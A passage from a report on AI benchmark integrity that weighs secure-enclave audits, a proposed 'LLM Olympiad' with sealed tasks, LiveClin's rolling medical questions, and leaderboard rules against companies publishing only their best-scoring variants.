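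Both sides have to do this work, and they may have to repeat much of it with each new partner. For now, an organiser with a small staff could therefore test fewer models this way than by sending out its questions. AVERI took no payment for the pilot and refuses cash from leading AI companies. MINT Research reports that Miles Brundage, who runs AVERI, has suggested that the industry could pool money for such audits, or that audited companies could pay without choosing the auditor.

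The pilot also used a small and fairly old model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) is dated July 2025, and Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Evaluation* (2026) reported scores for a successor in March 2026. The pilot model ran on one H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights would need at least 13 such chips just to store the weights, and the chips would have to exchange encrypted data as they worked. Trask and colleagues name this as their next step. Testing AI agents would add another difficulty, because the games in ARC-AGI-3, for example, would have to run in the enclave too, and an agent that needs the web would need a connection out of it.

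Secrecy also does not improve the questions. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* warns that version 1.0 of AILuminate uses artificial prompts, tests only single exchanges and has substantial uncertainty, partly because the software that grades the answers makes mistakes. AVERI avoided software grading errors by using human graders, but this would make its results hard to compare with AILuminate's published grades. Google could not challenge a faulty prompt or a mistaken grade because it saw neither prompts nor answers. Serious errors remained in FrontierMath for over a year when only its questions were secret, and errors could last longer in a test that also hides the answers. Publishing retired prompts would let outsiders check them.

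An enclave's clearest benefit is that it removes one reason for refusing to test a model. ARC Prize's objection to testing Claude Fable 5, for example, would not have arisen, because Anthropic would have had no prompts to keep. Hospitals have a similar problem with patient records. *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that MLCommons' MedPerf platform now lets developers test medical models on patient data in an enclave. But an enclave does not limit how many variants a company tests, so a company could still run 27, as Meta apparently did on Chatbot Arena, and publish only the best score.

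### The LLM Olympiad

In March 2026, Cruz and Aji proposed keeping the questions secret only until the test is over. They modelled this on the International Mathematical Olympiad, whose contestants prepare broadly and see the problems on the day. Organisers would publish the rules in advance, including time limits, scoring and answer format, but not the kinds of task. Researchers would propose tasks, and a committee would choose and edit them. The committee would then publish a digital fingerprint of the encrypted tasks so that anyone could check later that nobody had changed them.

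Entrants would submit their models before seeing any tasks. Companies that keep their weights secret would instead commit to a particular version on their own servers. The organisers would run every entry in one harness, publish the scores, and then release the tasks, the scoring code and the harness. Task authors could not normally enter models in the same round.

Sealing the tasks protects well against contamination, and freezing the models adds to that protection. A leak from a semi-private set can spoil every later test, but a leak during an Olympiad would be nearly harmless, because the entered models are already fixed and the tasks are about to become public. A new task may still resemble something already on the web, and a dishonest company could change the model behind its server, or have people answer the questions, during the test. Cruz and Aji suggest repeating a few questions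 to catch unstable answers, but this would not catch a company that cheated carefully. They recommend reporting results from companies' servers separately, as less certain. An enclave could remove this uncertainty, since it would show which software had produced the answers.

Freezing also prevents adaptive overfitting within a round, because nobody sees a score until every model is fixed. Extra entries therefore add little error. The proposal allows each team only one entry. A small event would probably need that limit to save computing time, but there is little statistical reason for it if the organisers publish all the scores.

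Selective publication is harder to prevent. Teams would still choose their entry from many private versions, although the official score would be a fair measure of the one they chose. A company that expects to do badly could stay away. Organisers would also need to bar teams from withdrawing after seeing a score, or the Olympiad would lose one of its main advantages over Chatbot Arena.

The single harness removes differences in how teams run their models, but Cruz and Aji go too far in arguing that differences in scores would then reflect differences in models. A common harness can still suit some models better than others, and GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the harness. The proposal partly allows for this problem with a separate track for systems that use tools. It also requires the organisers to rerun every entry if they find a fault in the harness.

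Cruz and Aji had not run a pilot, and they acknowledge that their evidence supports the need for such an event but does not test the event itself. They also warn that a few tasks may not represent what models can do. If a model's scores on an Olympiad's ten tasks had a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of its average would be about 4.7 points, even if each task contained thousands of questions. More tasks would help, but each round would need a new set because the old tasks are released. Task authors would do much of this work, writing difficult problems and keeping them secret for an event with no reputation yet. The organisers would have to pay for computing and manage conflicts of interest, and teams without much computing power might need a subsidy to enter.

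### Replacing the questions: LiveClin

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) plan to release a new edition of their medical benchmark, *LiveClin*, every six months. They built the first edition from case reports that journals published in the first half of 2025. OpenAI's o3 model turned each report into a sequence of multiple-choice questions that follow the patient from first examination to later treatment. A second copy of o3 criticised the questions, a third rejected flawed ones, and physicians checked the rest. The first edition has 6,605 questions on 1,407 cases.

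In a preliminary study, GPT-5 got up to 45.0% of cases right when the reports predated the end of its training data, and nearly 10 points less on later ones. Wang and colleagues attribute such drops to contamination and outdated medical knowledge. The newer cases may also have been harder, and comparing physicians' scores on both sets could have shown this. Another weakness is that the study used o3, one of the strongest models on the test, to write and filter the questions, so the ones it kept may suit it.

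The questions are public, so each edition is fresh only for models whose training ended before it appeared. Refreshing a smaller private set every month would shorten the exposure and leave less time to tune models to it. Wang and colleagues report that 1,772 hours of checking by 239 physicians cost $42,304, or about $23 for each case that passed. At that rate, checking 100 new cases a month would cost about $2,300. The scores would also be less precise, with the standard error of the best model's 35.7% rising from 1.3 points on 1,407 cases to 4.8 points on 100.

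Replacing the questions also affects which models appear in the table. Scores from different editions are comparable only if the organisers rerun the older models on the new questions, which costs money and becomes impossible once a company withdraws a model. If organisers test only new releases, the table will gradually fill with models that were tested on different questions. Keeping some questions from one month to the next would make scores easier to compare, but would expose those questions for longer.

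### Rules that need no new technology

Organisers could make selection visible with three rule changes. The Ladder limits what entrants learn from repeated scores, but readers still cannot see how many candidates an entrant tried.

Each entrant would register its candidates with the organisers before the first official scoring, giving a dated list, the settings for each and its method of choosing among them. If the entrant added its question-by-question results on the development set, the organisers could also estimate how similar the candidates were, and so apply Yang and Chen's test to a published lead. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes considered a related approach after several national institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B on a reading benchmark. The institutes followed the same broad plan but wrote their prompts differently, and such choices significantly affected results.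 The network discussed registering experiments in advance and agreeing how to report negative results.

Developers would bear most of the burden. They would have to keep records and tell the organisers how much they experiment, which they may regard as a trade secret. Organisers would have to store the lists securely, though they could publish just the number of candidates. The rule would catch few deliberate cheats, but it would give honest developers a reason to count their candidates, which they currently lack.

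**Publishing every official run.** If readers could see all 27 scores from one company, they could check whether the scores differed by more than chance would explain. If they did not, the average would be a better guide to the released model than the highest score. Organisers could replace the names of unreleased models with codes and publish the scores on a fixed date, such as 90 days after the test. Unlike ARC Prize's deadline, a fixed date would cover versions that are never released. Publishing scores in batches would also give rival teams less information for tuning their models.

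This rule would embarrass developers and reveal clues about their unreleased products. Organisers might lose entrants, since private scores are part of what attracts companies to Chatbot Arena. Several organisers would probably have to adopt the rule together, because one that adopted it alone would risk losing companies to a rival leaderboard. The double-blind pilot would have broken the rule, because Google received a report that the public has not seen. That may have been a reasonable concession to get a company to take part in a first trial, but an official leaderboard could not work that way.

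**Giving a reason for each missing score.** The Canadian government's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from ISED, advises evaluators to provide enough information for others to understand, trust and use results responsibly. Leaderboards could apply this to missing scores by putting a short code in each empty cell: never submitted, refused under the admission rule, too expensive, unacceptable data terms, failed run, or still waiting. The codes would help researchers who estimate missing scores, because treating all gaps alike biases the estimate. A model that was too expensive to run may be excellent, whereas a developer that withdrew a model after seeing its score was probably disappointed.

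Organisers would spend a few minutes on each model and occasionally have to argue with a company that objects to its code. Naming a refused model that is still unreleased would reveal that it exists, so for those models the organisers could instead publish a yearly count of refusals under each rule.
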